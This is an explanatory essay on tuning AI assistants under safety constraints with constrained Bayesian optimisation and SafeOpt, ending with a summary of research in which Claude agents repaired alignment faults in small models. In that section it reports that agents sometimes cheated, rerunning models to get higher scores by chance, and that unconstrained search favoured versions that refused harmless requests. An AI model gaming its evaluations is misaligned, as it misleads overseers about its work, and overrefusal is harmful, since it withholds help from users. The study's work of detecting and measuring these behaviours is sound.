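Developers also want a useful assistant. If they combine usefulness and safety into one score, a large gain in usefulness can offset more harm. For example, suppose the score is usefulness minus five times the failure rate in per cent. An assistant with a usefulness of 90 that fails 2.5 per cent of the time scores 77.5, while one with a usefulness of 80 that fails 1 per cent of the time scores only 75. If the developer has decided that no assistant may fail more than 2 per cent of the time, the first should not be eligible. The developer can instead treat the limit as a constraint and maximise usefulness only among configurations whose failure rate is within it.

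*Constrained Bayesian optimisation* fits one Gaussian process to usefulness and another to each constraint. The probability that a configuration meets a limit *t* is Φ((*t* − μ)/σ), as in the search for safe driving scenarios. The search multiplies the expected improvement in usefulness by the probability of meeting each constraint, then tests the configuration with the highest product.

For example, suppose one configuration has an expected improvement of 0.73 and a predicted failure rate of 2.5 per cent, and another has an expected improvement of 0.46 and a predicted failure rate of 1.5 per cent. Both predicted failure rates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the limit is 2 per cent, the first has a 16 per cent chance of meeting it and the second an 84 per cent chance. Multiplying each expected improvement by the chance of meeting the limit gives 0.12 and 0.39, so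 the search tests the second configuration.

This rule runs every test on the chosen configuration, which is wasteful if a usefulness benchmark costs $100 and a red-teaming exercise $2,000. Wang Lin, Ungredda and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimisation*, instead choose the configuration and the test together. They score each configuration by multiplying its predicted usefulness by its probability of meeting every limit, and would recommend the one with the highest score. For each possible test, they estimate how much its result would raise the highest score, and divide by the test's price. A constraint that every promising configuration satisfies easily, such as a generous limit on response time, is then rarely tested.

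Judging each test separately can confine the search to configurations similar to those already tested. In an unexplored region, a usefulness test seems pointless because the configuration may break a limit, and a safety test seems pointless because the configuration may not be useful. Wang Lin and colleagues therefore also consider running all the tests on one configuration, and weigh their combined value against the total resources they require. If they choose this option, they still skip the test for any constraint that the configuration almost certainly satisfies. They report better results than existing methods, but on artificial functions, where the shape of a constraint is easier to learn than that of a red-teaming score would be.

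Their recommendation rule is also too lenient for serious harm. It multiplies usefulness by the probability of meeting the limit, so an assistant with a usefulness of 90 and a 70 per cent chance of meeting the limit (63) ranks above one with a usefulness of 60 and a 99 per cent chance (59.4), even though the first has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe. A developer can instead require a minimum probability of meeting the limit, such as 95 per cent, before considering usefulness.

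### Trying only what the model predicts to be safe

Constrained Bayesian optimisation may test many configurations that break the limit before it finds a good one that meets it. This is acceptable in a sealed laboratory, but not if the test itself can harm someone, as when agents reached external systems during evaluations. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) distinguishes ordinary constraints, which a search may break any number of times, from safety constraints, where each violation causes an irreversible loss. The number of safety violations allowed during a search is its *safety budget*, which is often zero.

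*SafeOpt* is the best-known method for such problems. Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, describe a version that starts from configurations already known to be safe and repeats these steps:

1. Fit Gaussian processes to the objective and each safety measure, and calculate a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ for every configuration.
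2. Put a configuration in the *safe set* if the lower bound of each safety measure is above its limit.
3. Within the safe set, find the *maximisers*, whose upper bound for the objective is at least as high as the best lower bound there, and the *expanders*, where a good result would add new configurations to the safe set.
4. Test the maximiser or expander with the widest interval.

In the earlier filter example, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 scored 78 and 86. Suppose further tests use live traffic, no test may score below 75, and β is 2.

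| Threshold | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 82.1 | 3.0 | 76.1 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 86.0 | 1.2 | 83.6 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 83.8 | 4.0 | 75.8 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 80.9 | 5.0 | 70.9 | No |

Of the three safe thresholds, 0.8 has the widest interval. Its upper bound of 91.8 is above 86, so it could be the best threshold. It is also an expander, because a score of 91.8 there would raise the lower bound at 1.0 to about 80 and make that threshold safe to try. SafeOpt therefore tests 0.8 next.

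SafeOpt's guarantee that it will probably never break the limit depends on the Gaussian process being right about how quickly scores can change. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) points out that most safe methods assume somebody has supplied the correct settings, while in practice people choose them very cautiously or by trial and error. The search may break the limit if the settings assume too much smoothness, and it will use many tests on tiny steps if they assume too little.

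In the example, suppose scores really change over half the distance that the developer assumed, so that the correlation between thresholds is exp(−50*d*²) instead of exp(−12.5*d*²). The predicted score at a threshold of 0.8, based on the same two results, is then 80.8, with a standard deviation of 4.95. The lower bound is 70.9, so 0.8 is outside the safe set. The developer who assumed the smoother curve would have run the test believing that the risk of a score below 75 was about 1 per cent, when it was about 12 per cent.

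The original version of SafeOpt makes a related assumption, that the user knows *L*, the steepest rate at which scores can change. Kim and colleagues call this a strong assumption in practice. SafeOpt treats an untested configuration as safe if the lower bound at a safe configuration, minus *L* times the distance between the two, is still above the limit. Both versions also need a safe starting point. Because they expand outwards from it, they may never reach a better group of configurations on the other side of an unsafe region.

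With β = 2, a configuration at the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3 per cent chance of breaking the limit, even if the model is right. After 30 such tests with independent outcomes, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50 per cent. A guarantee for a whole search therefore needs a larger β, which makes the safe set smaller and the search slower.

Rothfuss and colleagues reduce the guesswork by learning the settings from earlier, related searches. On test functions and a precision motion system, their method found good solutions with fewer tests and without loss of safety. An AI developer with records from tuning previous models could try the same if the new model responds similarly to its settings. SafeOpt would still suit only the tuning of a few numerical settings, such as a filter threshold or a limit on an agent's spending, because a safe result with one system prompt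 does not show that a similar prompt is safe.

### Held-out tests in Anthropic's automated research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a search with much the same structure as the seven steps. Teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix faults in small open-weight models, one fault at a time. These faults included agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received the model's scores, and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

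The researchers gave each set of tests a different role. The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the questions. A further benchmark was hidden from the agents in files that only a separate evaluation program could read. The researchers used this hidden benchmark to choose the best of the leading methods for the later tests. They then ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios and holds conversations with the model under test. Petri served as the reserved test because the researchers had not used it to select anything.

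For all ten faults, the method that scored highest on the agents' own benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also did better than the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the agents' benchmark scores are biased upwards, since each winner is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The agents sometimes exploited this noise on purpose. Of 1,601 proposed methods, the researchers classed 39 as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

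Using several benchmarks mattered because gains on one barely carried over to others. When a team working on hidden instructions optimized for only one benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap to a perfect score there. The method was also tested on two related benchmarks that the team had not used, where it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 per cent on the other.

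The researchers also audited methods from different places in the ranking, the comparison the stopping rule requires. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Fault | Untrained model | Near the bottom | Lowest tenth | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Hidden instructions | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The methods at the top of the ranking did almost no better in the audit than those in the middle, though their benchmark scores were higher. Because they tested only four methods for each of two faults, the researchers do not claim that audit results always level off this way. But a developer who saw this pattern partway through a search would have good reason to stop.

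The researchers also treated usefulness as a constraint. In a longer experiment, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and the researchers rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best version that passed scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too many harmless requests. Without the constraint, the search would have selected a version that gained part of its safety score by refusing more often.

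The checks were lenient, however. In the main experiments, a method failed a capability check only if it scored clearly worse than the original, so a small, noisy test was easier to pass. All ten winning models passed even though their instruction-following scores fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer should not use this kind of check for a safety limit. With 400 attacks and a limit of 2 per cent, a configuration could have up to 13 failures and still pass if the developer rejected only clear violations at the 5 per cent level. If the developer instead required clear evidence that the rate was below 2 per cent, the configuration could have no more than three.

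Nobody graded the models' replies by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the main Petri audits, and the agents that proposed the methods were also Claude models, so the reserved test may share blind spots with the rest of the search. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier project from the same programme, also used an AI agent to repair safety faults and measured success with targeted safety evaluations.

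In the experiment closest to commercial practice, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so the audit had become the proxy. The 65 per cent still needs to be confirmed with a test that Sonnet 5 did not use.
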